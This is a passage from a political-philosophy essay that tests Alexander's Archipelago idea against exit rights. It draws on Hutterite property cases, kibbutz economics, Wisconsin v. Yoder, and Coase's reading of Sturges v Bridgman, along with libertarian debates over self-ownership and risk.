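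This evidence supports Alexander's doubt, but it doesn't settle whether exit would discipline a community on his islands. People can respond to a policy without thinking of it as politics. *Economic Freedom As a Constraint-Relaxing Mechanism* (Du, 2026) contrasts research on wages and housing costs with the economist Charles Tiebout's idea of "voting with one's feet", in which households choose among states by their taxes, regulation and public services. A family that leaves because it can't afford a house may be reacting to planning laws, even if it tells a survey that it moved for housing. American states are also much more alike than Alexander's communities would be, because federal law limits how far they can differ, and more people would surely leave a place that banned their religion than one that raised the sales tax. Nor are residents of American states offered a free flight out.

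The voter files suggest that communities may shape what their members want, which is a different problem for Archipelago. Brown and colleagues cite research showing that where children grow up shapes their later politics, and that where adults live now influences theirs. Webster puts it more strongly: "Places shape people more than people sort into places". If that's right, many people stay in a community because it has taught them to like it, and a low exit rate is little evidence that they would have chosen it. Alexander's compulsory class is meant to address this, but an hour a week with a UniGov teacher is a weak influence compared with a whole childhood.

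Someone who does move for politics may also find that the destination changes. In the 2026 midterm elections, Texas, Arizona, North Carolina and Georgia all shifted towards the Democrats. Political Wire's *Red State Refugees Find Fewer Places to Run* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that some conservatives who had left California were returning, figuring they might as well enjoy the weather. A charter that was hard to amend would protect Alexander's settlers against some of this, but their children would then live under rules they could hardly change.

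### The empty islands and the missing vote

An anonymous critic on the forum LessWrong argued in *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* that the whole proposal depends on the magician, who supplies empty land, so the rest doesn't apply to a world where people already live everywhere. Commenters replied that no model carries over completely, but that Archipelago is useful for judging whether a change such as California's secession would move the world closer to it or further away. Alexander similarly admits that the real world lacks "a vast frontier of unsettled land". He calls Archipelago a pure case for comparison and suggests building subcultures and online communities, which don't require an island.

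That reply is good enough for a thought experiment, but it doesn't help a designer trying to build the system. Unclaimed islands let founders start a community without taking anything from anyone, and they give every dissatisfied group somewhere to go. Once every island is settled, a new group can get land only from people who already have it. UniGov must then either stop handing out galleons or decide which communities hold more than their share.

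The same critic complains that nobody controls UniGov. Alexander doesn't explain who serves in its army, who chooses the teachers or who sets the curriculum. A superintelligent guardian would not need soldiers, but somebody would still have to write the curriculum. The communities also pay taxes to a government in which they have no stated say. Alexander imagines that they pay happily because UniGov protects them from pressure to conform. That explains why they might be loyal to a good UniGov, but not what they could do if it governed badly.

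Carson's *Exit and Voice* makes a related objection to every order that relies on exit alone. Some things, such as a workplace, a local power grid or a shared house, need a single policy. If the people who use them have no vote, the owner decides, and everyone else can "either submit or leave". Carson thinks this reduces freedom to a choice of landlords for people who lack the capital to found their own community. He wants people to be free to leave, but also to decide democratically wherever they need a common rule.

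A defender of Archipelago can answer that its communities may be democracies, and that anyone who values a vote can move to one. This works only if enough democratic communities are willing to admit newcomers. UniGov could require every community to give its members a vote, but then it would have to abolish the absolute monarchies that Alexander allows, and perhaps monasteries whose monks have promised to obey an abbot. Carson would probably accept abolishing at least the monarchies. A designer who wants to stay neutral between ways of life would find this harder to accept, because some people regard obedience as part of a good life.

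Carson's main target is Patchwork, a proposal by the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug. In the passage Carson quotes, Yarvin wants to replace existing governments with tens or hundreds of thousands of independent mini-countries. Yarvin describes the design as "all 'exit,' no 'voice.'" A joint-stock corporation would run each country "without regard to the residents' opinions", and residents who disliked how it was run should move.

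In the earlier version of his essay, Alexander calls Patchwork the same utopia as Archipelago, but Patchwork has no UniGov. Each country is sovereign, so no higher authority can make it let people leave. Its shareholders might allow exit anyway, because a country with a locked border would have trouble attracting new residents. But a company that already has all the residents it wants could earn more by keeping them in, especially if they owe it money. In Patchwork, the daughter in Alexander's story would have to ask the company to let her leave instead of going to a UniGov embassy for a ticket.

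## Leaving Hutterite colonies, kibbutzim and Amish settlements

Nozick never said what people who leave a community may take with them, but courts have had to decide. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada denied several lifelong Hutterites a share of the property of the Manitoba colony that had expelled them.

Hutterites are Anabaptist Christians who hold their goods in common, mostly on large farming colonies in western Canada and the northern United States. Esau explains in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* that members may own nothing privately. The land, farm and workshops are in effect church property, which the colony holds in trust for everyone's use. A Hutterite usually lives and works on the colony "from the cradle to the grave". If he leaves, he takes only his skills unless the colony gives him something.

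### Who owned the colony

The men in *Hofer* had joined the Radio Church of God, and the colony expelled them for it. Under the colony's articles of association, a member who left or lost his membership had no claim on the assets. The majority of the court enforced that rule. They treated the colony and the church as inseparable because the colony existed so that Hutterites could live out their religion. The colony therefore no longer held its property for the benefit of men who had given up that religion. The majority also saw no threat to religious freedom, reasoning that a man may agree to give up certain assets if he ever leaves his church, and that he can still leave it.

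Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented and would have allowed the claim. He argued that religious freedom includes the freedom to give up a religion, and that a church can't make rules that take this freedom away from its members. In his view, it is almost impossible for a man to change his beliefs if he will lose everything he has worked for by doing so.

The judges disagreed about the baseline, that is, whether any of the property had ever belonged to the men. If none of it had, the colony took nothing from them and only declined to make them a gift. If their years of labour had earned them part of it, the colony fined them for changing their religion. A guardian could have watched everything that happened on the colony without learning which side was right.

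The men's signatures don't help much either. A Hutterite who grows up on a colony owns nothing at twenty, so he leaves with nothing if he refuses to join, just as he would if he joined and left later. Nobody has to threaten him into signing, because refusing means leaving everything he knows. Whether that makes his consent invalid depends on whether the colony already owed him something for growing up and working there.

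The men also hadn't asked to leave. An exit right therefore has to cover expulsion, or a community could avoid paying members who want to leave by expelling them first. If a community paid only the members it expelled, anyone who wanted to leave would have a reason to misbehave until it expelled him.

A later tax case shows how little the members owned even while they stayed. Judge Thurlow applied *Hofer* and found that the colony's farming profits belonged to its trustees. The members, individually or as a group, were entitled only to subsistence, so he limited each member's taxable income to the value of that subsistence.

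The courts do require fair procedure. In 1992, the Supreme Court of Canada voided the expulsion of a group of Hutterites from Lakeside, another Manitoba colony, because the colony hadn't given them adequate notice. According to Esau, the colony then gave proper notice and expelled them again. A Manitoba court upheld the second expulsion and ruled that the men had no claim to any of the colony's assets, although they had lived there all their lives. A guardian could enforce notice and an unbiased hearing without deciding who owns the colony's property, but the expelled members would still have no home.

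A much larger dispute arose in the 1990s, when the branch of the church to which all the Manitoba colonies belonged split over whether its senior elder had lost a vote of confidence. The roughly one hundred colonies divided almost evenly between the two groups, and some colonies were divided internally. Each side could claim that it was the true church and that the other had left. To stop the litigation, the leaders agreed to divide the assets of the disputed colonies in proportion to each side's numbers. A faction large enough to cause trouble therefore received its share, whereas a lone convert had received nothing. Esau suggests that courts could presume such a division whenever a church splits, though he admits that someone would have to distinguish a split from an ordinary expulsion or a change of religion.

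Judges have sometimes tried to decide which side of a split had left by comparing their doctrines. In 1904, the House of Lords awarded all the property of the Free Church of Scotland, including some 800 churches, to a tiny minority because the majority had departed from the original teaching. Parliament had to pass a law to divide the property fairly. American courts often refuse to hear such cases, and two declined to decide who owned Hutterite colonies during the schism. A guardian can't really abstain. If it does nothing, whichever side controls the colony keeps it, and when the other side tries to get in, the guardian must either stop them or let them through.

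The men from Lakeside also declined to counterclaim for the assets, because their religion forbade them to bring lawsuits. An exit right that paid only those who demanded payment would give people like them nothing. A guardian could pay every leaver automatically, but some would regard owning private property as a sin.

### How common property holds people in

Israeli kibbutzim are a useful comparison because their members hold property in common without the threat of damnation. Most are secular, and a member who leaves moves to an ordinary Israeli town where people speak the same language. Traditionally, a kibbutz paid its manager and its dishwasher the same, and members who left could not take a share of its wealth. Around 2010, some 120,000 people lived in about 270 kibbutzim.

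It is puzzling that kibbutzim shared equally for most of a century, because an economist would expect such communities to lose their best earners. Abramitzky points out in *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality–Incentives Trade-off* that people with high ability have an incentive to leave an equal-sharing community for higher wages outside, while less able people have a reason to join and everyone inside has a reason to work less hard.

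Part of his answer is that the common wealth kept members from leaving. In *The Limits of Equality* (2007), he used newly assembled data on the kibbutzim and found that the most productive members were the most likely to leave, and that a kibbutz's wealth acted as a "lock-in device". Members enjoyed the wealth only while they stayed, so a richer kibbutz could share more equally before its engineers began to consider leaving.

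Suppose that half the members of a kibbutz are engineers, who each produce 120 a year, and half are cooks, who each produce 60. They could earn the same amounts outside. The kibbutz's common property brings in another 40 per member, regardless of who the members are. If the kibbutz divides all of this equally, each member gets 130. An engineer would earn only 120 outside, so he stays, even though he would earn twice as much as a cook if he left.

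Now suppose that debts cut the income from the common property from 40 to 10 per member. Everyone then gets 100, and an engineer gains 20 by leaving. If all the engineers leave, the cooks have the remaining property to themselves and get 80 each. The cooks also get 80 if the kibbutz pays the engineers 120 to stay, so engineers and cooks stop sharing equally in both cases.

In the late 1980s, many kibbutzim that had borrowed heavily couldn't repay their debts after interest rates rose. The crisis hit some of them much harder than others, so Abramitzky could compare communities that held similar ideals but suddenly differed in wealth. The wealthier ones lost fewer members and stayed more egalitarian. Many kibbutzim have since begun to pay members according to their jobs. Abramitzky's comparison is better evidence about how wealth affects exit than a comparison of rich and poor kibbutzim in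 normal times, because a well-run community might be both rich and pleasant to live in. The crisis could still have affected exit in other ways, for instance by destroying members' confidence in the kibbutz's leaders.

The finding complicates any plan to give leavers a share of the property. If the engineer in the example could take his 40 a year of property income with him, he would have 160 outside against 130 inside, and he would leave even in good times. The cooks would then drop from 130 to 100. So the rule that leavers forfeit their share traps the engineer, but it also maintains the cooks' standard of living. He may even have wanted that rule when he joined. Someone who doesn't yet know whether he will be talented, healthy or lucky has reason to join a group that shares everything, but the sharing works as insurance only if the lucky can't withdraw their money once they know they are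 lucky.

A guardian can't tell from the exit rate whether a community that keeps leavers' property is trapping its members or insuring them. If the guardian treats the lost property as an illegitimate obstacle to exit, it will make equal-sharing communities harder to sustain. If it treats the loss as part of what members agreed to, it will leave some people without the means to go. The choice would hardly affect libertarian communities, whose members already own their savings.

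### Children who never joined

Kibbutz founders chose to join, but the children in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) had not chosen their community. That dispute was over schooling, not property. The Amish, like the Hutterites, descend from the Anabaptists, but Amish families own their own farms and businesses. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they turned 16. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy took their children out after the eighth grade, at 14 and 15, and a county court fined each father five dollars. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the fathers.

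The Amish accepted eight grades of school because children need to read the Bible, farm well and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school, which in their view taught competition and worldly success during the years when a child should be learning Amish work and preparing for baptism. John Hostetler, a scholar of Amish society, testified that compulsory high school could harm the children psychologically and would eventually destroy the Amish church community in the United States. Before the trial, the fathers' lawyer had suggested a compromise already in use in Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers spent three hours a week in an Amish vocational school and otherwise worked at home. The state superintendent turned it down.

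Wisconsin argued that some of the children would leave the Amish and be unprepared for life outside. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, called this argument "highly speculative". The state had given no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, or that those who left became burdens on society. Experts had praised the Amish system of learning by doing, and nobody in the Green County community was unemployed or had ever been known to receive public assistance. The majority thought people raised this way would readily find work.

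That is a narrow test of whether someone can leave. A young man who leaves at 18 may find work as a carpenter within a week and still have no realistic way to become a nurse or an engineer. By the majority's standard he is doing well, because he costs the public nothing. Whether he has lost anything depends on which lives his schooling should have kept open to him. The majority wrote that another year or two of school may be necessary to prepare a child for modern life, but not for life in a "separated agrarian community". Applying that distinction requires deciding in advance which life the child will lead.

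The majority in Wisconsin v. Yoder protected the Amish because their way of life was religious. The Amish would have lost if they had rejected modern values for philosophical and personal reasons, as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond. An American court can draw this distinction because the Constitution singles out religion, but a neutral guardian couldn't give a religious group an exemption that it refused to a philosophical one.

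The Supreme Court also did not expect the Amish to move. It acknowledged that they might find a more tolerant state or country, but said that the First Amendment was meant to prevent evils such as the forced migration of religious minorities. The Amish therefore had a right to keep their way of life in Wisconsin, though an Amish teenager who wanted a different life would probably have had to leave the community.

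Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, summarises reservations or replies from three of the justices. Byron White pointed out that many Amish children left on reaching adulthood and had to make their way like everybody else. William O. Douglas thought the majority should have asked the children, writing, "It is the student's judgment, not his parents', that is essential". He agreed with the result in the case of Frieda Yoder's father because Frieda, aged 15, had testified about her own views. He dissented for Vernon Yutzy and Barbara Miller, who had not testified, as the legal-education site Oyez Oyez Oh Yay explains. Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested that the children disagreed with their parents.

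Stewart's reply is weaker than it looks, because two of the three children didn't testify, so the record wouldn't show whether they disagreed with their parents. But Douglas's remedy has problems too. A girl of 15 who testifies in open court against her father's religion must go home with him afterwards. She also has to judge high school without having attended it. A guardian could question her in private and protect her from punishment, but it would still have to choose the age at which her answer counted and decide what she must know before giving it.

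### How many Amish children stay

The Amish have flourished since *Yoder*. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates the Amish population of North America at 421,200, up 32 percent since 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as young adults. On average, more than four of a couple's five children therefore join, so the community keeps growing even though many people leave.

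Amish retention seems to have risen over the twentieth century. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* reports a case study, cited by the historian Steven Nolt, in which the share who stayed rose from the upper 70s to 90 percent between the 1930s and 2000. Over the same decades, American teenagers came to spend much longer in school, which widened the gap between an Amish education and an ordinary one and might have made leaving harder. Growing prosperity might equally have made staying more attractive, and a case study can't separate the two effects.

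The differences between Amish groups are more informative. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, an undated repost of a news story, gives a defection rate below 6 percent for the more traditional families and about one half for the most progressive. In it, Donald Kraybill, a sociologist who studies the Amish, explained that strict groups live in more secluded places, where the outside world can seem distant and intimidating. Leaving is a smaller change for a young person from a progressive family, who might join a similar church that allows cars. The difficulty of leaving could explain this pattern, but strict communities could also offer a more satisfying life, or their doubters could have moved to looser groups long ago and raised their children there.

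The Amish baptise in late adolescence, when a young person promises to keep the rules of the church. Someone who leaves before baptism can usually still eat with her parents, but a baptised member who leaves faces shunning. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* says that only a few members leave after baptism. Each child gets a real choice, but at an age when most have finished their schooling at eighth grade and few have lived anywhere else, and the choice is hard to reverse.

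### Is freedom to leave enough?

Kukathas, whose archipelago of associations needs only freedom of association and exit, would accept both *Hofer* and *Yoder*. He holds that how much a person would lose by leaving affects her decision but not her freedom to make it. A singer whose opera house pays her a fortune would lose a lot by resigning, but she is still free to resign. Outsiders therefore have no authority to impose schooling on a community to make leaving easier. He does think that people who leave need a wider society that will let them in. But he wants to deny the state power over how communities bring up their children, and it would gain that power over every community if it could impose whatever education makes exit meaningful.

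In *Rights of Exit*, the philosopher Leslie Green (1998) questions whether a right to leave is enough to protect a group's members. Green begins with the many restrictions that churches, families and universities impose and that would be plainly unjust if a state imposed them. Members who complain may be told to "love it or leave it". Few liberals accept that answer from a state. If a government banned a religion, its citizens' freedom to emigrate wouldn't excuse the ban. Kukathas needs to explain why the answer is acceptable from a church. Kukathas had argued that people may freely take on substantial risks, but Green replies that the relevant question is whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a state that members need no other rights.

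Leaving may well be riskier for a Hutterite than for a Canadian who emigrates, since the Canadian can take her savings and telephone her mother. Kukathas also says that communities may not treat members in a cruel, inhuman or degrading way, but Green finds this limit hard to reconcile with the rest of Kukathas's argument. If the freedom to leave makes everything else acceptable, it's unclear why it doesn't make cruelty acceptable too. And if some treatment is unacceptable even when people could have left, a superintelligent guardian needs a list of such treatment.

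Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need the right to leave are the least able to use it. In many traditional communities, girls receive less schooling than boys, learn that their value lies in serving a family, and marry young, sometimes to men their parents have chosen. By the time a woman might want to leave, she may have several children, no money and no trade. Her brother, who has more education and more dealings with outsiders, can leave much more easily and has less reason to. A guardian that guaranteed both of them the same right to leave would treat them equally but do little to help her.

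Okin also doubted that women in this position should have to choose between submission and losing everything else they value. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) makes a similar complaint. States tend either to stay out of minority communities or to intervene with the criminal law. Women and girls rarely benefit when the state jails their relatives, and leaving often requires a woman to "leave her whole world behind", which she may be unable or unwilling to do. The paper argues that scholars get stuck between these two options because they overlook the state's part in making such women vulnerable. The same problem applies to a guardian such as Alexander's UniGov, which offers the unhappy daughter a plane ticket and threatens to burn down her city, when she may want neither.

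Kukathas can reply that Okin's argument has no obvious limit, because every upbringing makes some lives harder to choose. A child of atheist professors is unlikely to become a nun, but nobody proposes sending her to a convent for a term so that she can decide fairly. Okin's argument is strongest where a community gives girls less education than boys, since the boys' education is then a comparison from inside the community. That comparison doesn't help where a community keeps all its children equally ignorant, or where it gives boys and girls different educations that it regards as equally good.

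In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry tried to determine which costs a community may fairly impose on people who leave. He divided the costs of leaving into three kinds. Some are intrinsic to membership, as when a Catholic who leaves the church loses its sacraments. No government could prevent that loss, because the sacraments have no meaning outside the church. Others arise from other people's freedom of association. If a man's friends no longer want to eat with him, the state could restore his friendships only by forcing them to. The remaining costs, which Barry calls external, include penalties that a community has no right to attach to leaving, such as dismissal from an unrelated job. A state may forbid these penalties or compensate people for them.

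His scheme handles the easy cases well. It allows Amish families to shun a baptised member who leaves, however much it hurts. It would protect a former member sacked for his beliefs by an employer from his old church. A guardian could apply the scheme to much of what happens in a closed community, and it has the advantage of protecting those who stay as well as those who leave.

But the scheme can't settle *Hofer*. The men's loss is intrinsic, like losing the sacraments, if the colony's property belongs to the church, but it is an external penalty if the property belongs partly to the people who worked for it. Boycotts raise a similar problem. When every Amish family in a settlement stops buying from a shunned man's shop, each only exercises a right to shop elsewhere, but together they ruin him. Anyone who calls this illegitimate must think his neighbours owed him something, perhaps to judge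 his goods without regard to his religion. Many liberals think employers and shops have such a duty, but the Amish see no reason to keep commerce separate from faith.

### Three versions of an exit right

A designer could make the exit right in a guardian's rules stronger or weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* describes the differences using terms from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A person has a liberty to leave if she has no duty to stay. She has a claim if other people have a duty towards her, such as a duty not to block her way. She has an immunity if nobody can take away her right. Even the weakest useful exit right needs all three, since a liberty alone would allow her to leave but also allow her husband to stop her.

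The unlocked door rule might read: *Anyone may leave any community at any time. Nobody may use force or threats of force to stop a leaver, and no promise or community rule can remove this right.* This is close to what Kukathas wants, and John Locke allowed something similar. In the passage Green discusses, Locke said that a man who had consented to a government only tacitly, by enjoying land under its protection, could give up the land and join another commonwealth. The land stayed under the old government's rule.

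This version has the fewest parts, but applying it still requires a position on ownership. If a Hutterite drives off in the colony's truck, the guardian must stop him or let him go. Since the rule doesn't cover property, the guardian would presumably enforce existing titles, which treats the colony's title as fair even against a man whose thirty years of work paid for the truck. The word "anyone" also needs an age limit, because a six-year-old who runs away from home isn't exercising a right to leave. Below that age, the rule lets parents bring up a child however they like, even without telling the child that other communities exist.

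A right to leave that includes schooling adds a duty to prepare children to use that right. *Before the age of decision, every child must learn to read, to speak a language that people outside understand, and to do some work that outsiders pay for. Every child must also learn what other communities exist, and someone independent must ask her in private whether she wants to stay.* The Amish in *Yoder* might have accepted the reading and the work, since they already taught both. They would have resisted much of the rest if it meant their adolescents spending several years among outsiders.

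This rule depends on the assumption that a good upbringing leaves a child able to live in some way her parents would not choose. Someone who believes that innocence of the world is part of a good life, or that a child who learns to doubt risks her soul, will reject that assumption for reasons central to her faith. The designer can reduce the conflict by keeping the curriculum short, but he can't remove it, because a child who sees even a list of other communities learns that her parents' way is optional. He also can't promise that every community will survive the lessons. Green distinguishes a culture's survival from its security, meaning protection against unfair pressure to conform to the majority. A designer could promise only security, but he would then have to explain why a compulsory lesson about the majority's way of life is fair pressure.

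A right to leave that includes schooling and a share of property also answers Nozick's question about what the leaver takes out. *Everyone who leaves a community, or is expelled from it, receives a share of its common property.* Setting the size of the share requires a theory of fair ownership. Equal shares would reward a man who joined last week as much as one who has worked for forty years. Shares in proportion to labour would leave little for someone who has been ill since childhood, and the guardian would have to decide how much a mother's unpaid work was worth. A fixed sum, enough for a year's rent and food, would avoid both calculations and would probably have met the most urgent needs of the men in *Hofer*. It assumes that leavers have a claim to a start in life but not to the wealth they helped create. If a community were too poor to pay even that, the guardian would have to take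 the money from uninvolved outsiders.

The designer must also decide whether members may sign away their share. If they may, every Hutterite colony will put a waiver in its articles, and the men in *Hofer* would lose again. If they may not, adults can't give up private property for good even if they want to, and a kibbutz can't offer its cooks an equal income that depends on departing engineers leaving their wealth behind. One compromise would enforce the waiver against adults who joined from outside but not against people born in the community, who had nothing else when they signed. This assumes that children acquire a claim on property by growing up among the people who hold it. Most parents would accept that for their own family's house, but Hutterites deny it.

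## Sturges v Bridgman and the question of who interferes with whom

Neighbours can disagree about who is entitled to make noise and who is entitled to quiet, much as the judges in *Hofer* disagreed about who had owned a farm. An English court had to decide such a case in 1879. According to London Law Map's *Sturges v Bridgman (1878) 11 Ch.D. 852* (2014), a confectioner named Bridgman had a kitchen behind his premises on Wigmore Street in London, where his staff pounded loaf sugar, meat and other hard things in two large mortars. One mortar had stood there for more than 60 years and the other for more than 26. The kitchen backed onto the garden of a doctor, Octavius Sturges, who had no trouble from it for eight years. In 1873 he built a consulting room at the end of the garden, sharing a wall with the kitchen, and found that the noise and vibration disturbed his work. He asked the court to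 stop the pounding.

English law lets people acquire some rights by long use, and Bridgman argued that more than twenty years of pounding had given him a right to go on. The court disagreed and stopped the noise. e-lawresources' *Sturges v Bridgman* explains that the years before the consulting room existed didn't count, because nobody next door could have sued over the mortars then. A neighbour's silence is poor evidence of consent if he had no power to object. The judge also thought the neighbourhood mattered. *Case: Sturges v Bridgman (1879)*, from tutor2u, quotes his remark that a nuisance in Belgrave Square, a square of mansions, "would not necessarily be so in Bermondsey", a district of tanneries.

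### Reciprocal harm

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase used the case to argue that the problem of harm is reciprocal. People usually ask how to stop A from harming B, but restraining A harms A. The confectioner loses if the court silences the mortars, and the doctor loses if it doesn't. The court has to decide which of them may harm the other, and Coase wanted it to avoid the more serious harm. Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) contrasts him with an earlier economist, Arthur Pigou, who implicitly assumed that the party who isn't polluting has a right to be free of the pollution. Coase saw two people who wanted to use the same resource in incompatible ways, and he didn't assume that either already had the right to it.

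Suppose pounding sugar in that kitchen earns the confectioner an extra £300 a year, and quiet is worth £200 a year to the doctor. The result depends on who holds the right and what it costs to negotiate a deal.

| Who holds the right | Yearly cost of a deal | What happens | Confectioner gains | Doctor gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, to quiet | £0 | Pounding continues; confectioner pays £250 | £50 | £250 |
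| Confectioner, to noise | £0 | Pounding continues; nobody pays | £300 | £0 |
| Doctor, to quiet | £120 | Pounding stops | £0 | £200 |
| Confectioner, to noise | £120 | Pounding continues; nobody pays | £300 | £0 |

When bargaining costs nothing, the pounding continues whoever holds the right, because it is worth more to the confectioner than quiet is to the doctor. If the doctor holds the right, the confectioner buys his permission for between £200 and £300 a year (the table uses £250). If the confectioner holds it, the doctor would offer at most £200 a year, and the confectioner would refuse. The kitchen is used the same way under both rules, but the confectioner is £250 a year poorer when the doctor holds the right.

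If lawyers and haggling cost £120 a year, nobody would make a deal that gains only £100, so a right to quiet would stop the more valuable activity. If bargaining were free and a cheap remedy existed, such as moving the mortars to another wall for £30 a year, the two men would agree to it under either rule. The confectioner would pay for the move if the doctor had a right to quiet, and the doctor would pay if he had none.

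A guardian ordered to stop interference therefore can't know what to do about the two men until someone has set a baseline for what each is entitled to. If Sturges is entitled to quiet, Bridgman interferes with him every time he pounds sugar. If people may work as they like in their own kitchens, Sturges would be interfering if he disabled Bridgman's mortars, and the guardian would protect the pounding.

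As with the boatman and the swimmer, the baseline affects what counts as valid consent. Bridgman might offer to stop pounding for £350 a year. If he has a right to pound, he is selling something he owns, but otherwise he is demanding money to stop committing a violation.

Some baselines don't require the guardian to judge whether medicine is worthier than confectionery. The guardian could protect whoever came first, which would have favoured Bridgman, but the first settlers in a place would then decide what everyone born later must put up with. It could follow the custom of the neighbourhood, as the judge suggested, but people in Bermondsey would then be entitled to less quiet because they already had less. It could also give the right to whoever would pay more for it, which favours people with more money.

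### Whether freedom can supply the baseline

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that libertarians can't get the baseline from freedom itself, by choosing whichever rights leave people free, because their definitions are circular. As Cohen reads Nozick, a society is just if nobody violates anyone's rights, which means that nobody restricts anyone's freedom. But Nozick uses the moralised account of freedom, in which only a violation of rights can restrict it. In the kitchen case, the court's order doesn't restrict Bridgman's freedom because he has no right to pound. He has no right to pound because pounding interferes with Sturges, and it interferes because Sturges has a right to quiet. The same argument would work equally well for Bridgman if it started from a right to pound.

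A libertarian can break the circle by basing rights on something other than freedom, usually self-ownership, the idea that each person owns her own body as fully as anyone can own anything. Rights can then define freedom without depending on it. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't decide the case, because both men own their bodies and somebody still has to say whether Sturges's ownership of his ears includes a right to silence.

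Some defenders of self-ownership add that everyone's rights must be compatible, so stopping a man from violating your control over yourself can't violate his control over himself. That condition rules out giving both Sturges a right to quiet and Bridgman a right to pound. But it allows either right on its own, so the guardian can't use it to decide which to enforce.

Zwolinski avoids the circle by rejecting the moralised account. In *Against Moralized Freedom*, he points out that Herbert Spencer, a hero to many libertarians, and Cohen, a socialist, both thought that property restricts freedom. The libertarian must then explain why the freedoms that property protects matter more than the ones it takes away.

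Lester (2022) makes the most ambitious reply in *A reply to Frederick 2013*, complaining that Nozick has no explicit theory of liberty. Lester thinks libertarians must be relying on an unstated idea of liberty that comes before property, and that someone ought to state it. If someone could state it without ranking ways of life, a guardian's designer would have the missing baseline. But such a theory has to settle the dispute between Sturges and Bridgman without assuming that either owns anything relevant. If it measures liberty by the costs people impose on one another, Coase's point applies again, because each man bears a cost if the other gets his way over the noise.

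### Breath, light and exhaust

A guardian could say that whoever sends something across a boundary is the one who interferes. That would be Bridgman, since sound travelled from his kitchen to Sturges's consulting room and nothing travelled back. Oddly, the same rule would give Bridgman no complaint if Sturges built so high that the kitchen needed lamps all day, because nothing would have crossed the wall. The more serious difficulty is that everybody sends things across other people's boundaries all the time. Bus passengers breathe in the air that others breathe out, and a porch light falls on the neighbour's curtains.

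Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Trivial Rights Infringements* (2016) gives the example of backing a car out of the driveway. A few particles of your exhaust settle in the neighbour's lungs, and if she refuses to allow this at any price, you may not drive.

The philosopher David Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, develops this into an argument against strict self-ownership. He imagines a pollutant from cars, planes, lawnmowers and toaster factories that does nothing worse than make people's skin itch once a year. But people own their skin and haven't agreed to expose it to the pollutant. Libertarians normally say that a right holds however small the harm, which is why the state may not take even a little of your blood to help someone who needs it more. By the same reasoning, it should take as much social good to justify making you itch as taking your spare kidney.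 Since the pollutant lands on a great many people, strict self-ownership would shut down much of the world's economy and perhaps forbid most fires.

Sobel thinks the trouble is that libertarians expect moralised liberty to come with plenty of options and freedom of movement. A guardian that strictly enforced every boundary could report complete freedom in the moralised sense even if everyone stayed at home to avoid breathing on others.

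### Nozick on risk and compensation

Nozick had already raised the difficulty in a chapter on risk in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he asks why people should be forbidden to cross a boundary without permission if they compensate the victim. He defines full compensation as enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened. Sobel calls the policy of allowing compensated crossings "cross and compensate" and reads Nozick as accepting it within limits.

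Fully compensating Sturges for his lost quiet would cost Bridgman £200, so Bridgman would keep the whole £100 gain, although a negotiation might have divided it. Nozick calls this split unfair and arbitrary. Sobel replies that the law could require a larger payment. Nozick also worries that people would hardly feel safe if strangers could break their arms and pay afterwards. Sobel doubts that a libertarian can use this argument, because people may also reasonably fear that nobody will pull them out of a well, and libertarians don't think this fear gives them a right to be rescued.

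Risk is harder, because most risky acts never harm anyone. Nozick considers multiplying the probability of a harm by its size and calling an act a violation if the result reaches some threshold. But in Nozick's own natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so it is hard to see how the threshold could be more than a penny. A one-in-a-million chance of doing someone £10,000 of damage would then be a violation. Nozick admits that he can't find a principled way to set the threshold.

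Small risks also add up, as in UniGov's carbon rule. Banning every act that contributes to a danger would be needlessly strict when a few of them would do no harm. Somebody must then choose which acts to allow, and Nozick suggests that a society might allow the more valuable ones. A train may endanger a passer-by at least as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with one bullet and enough chambers, but people might decide that trains are worth the risk and the game isn't. Nozick's difficulty was that nobody in a state of nature has the means or the authority to decide this. A guardian would have the means, but it could hardly judge which activities are valuable enough without comparing ways of life.

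Another policy is to pay everyone who bears a risk, whether or not it leads to harm. Nozick thinks this is the fairest arrangement, but that calculating and collecting the payments would cost far too much. He therefore considers Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks, since each gains the freedom to impose them in return. Nozick objects that a child killed by a car gained little from such an agreement. An Amish family in a buggy also has reason to object, since cars endanger them far more than they endanger drivers.

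A guardian could avoid Fried's rough bargain by working out every risk and sending the payments itself. That would meet Nozick's practical objection but not Sobel's. Sobel describes a man like Howard Hughes, who is very rich, terrified of contamination and uninterested in what industry produces. By his own standards, no payment could compensate him for slightly dirtier air. A human court might find a way to ignore him, but a guardian that enforced the rule perfectly would make everyone else stop polluting his air.

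Compensation is also a problem when the harm is death. A billion people might each accept a few pence for a one-in-a-billion chance of being killed by a pollutant. On average, one of them would die, and if the guardian owes compensation for actual harm, it can't pay that person enough. Nozick suggests that people could sell in advance the right to any payment due after their deaths, and so enjoy some of the money, but he concedes that this wouldn't fully compensate the victim.

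### Elbow room and the threshold

Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka, who combine self-ownership with more equal claims to natural resources, accept that the strict version goes too far. It would condemn a man who accidentally flicked someone's hand with a chip of stone from a hundred yards away while putting out a dangerous fire. They consider exceptions for crossings that are very unlikely, trivial, unforeseeable or enormously beneficial to others. Sobel replies that an exception for unlikely crossings would let a state run a lottery for people's organs, as long as each person's chance of losing was small enough. Many acts just below the limit could still add up to a serious danger.

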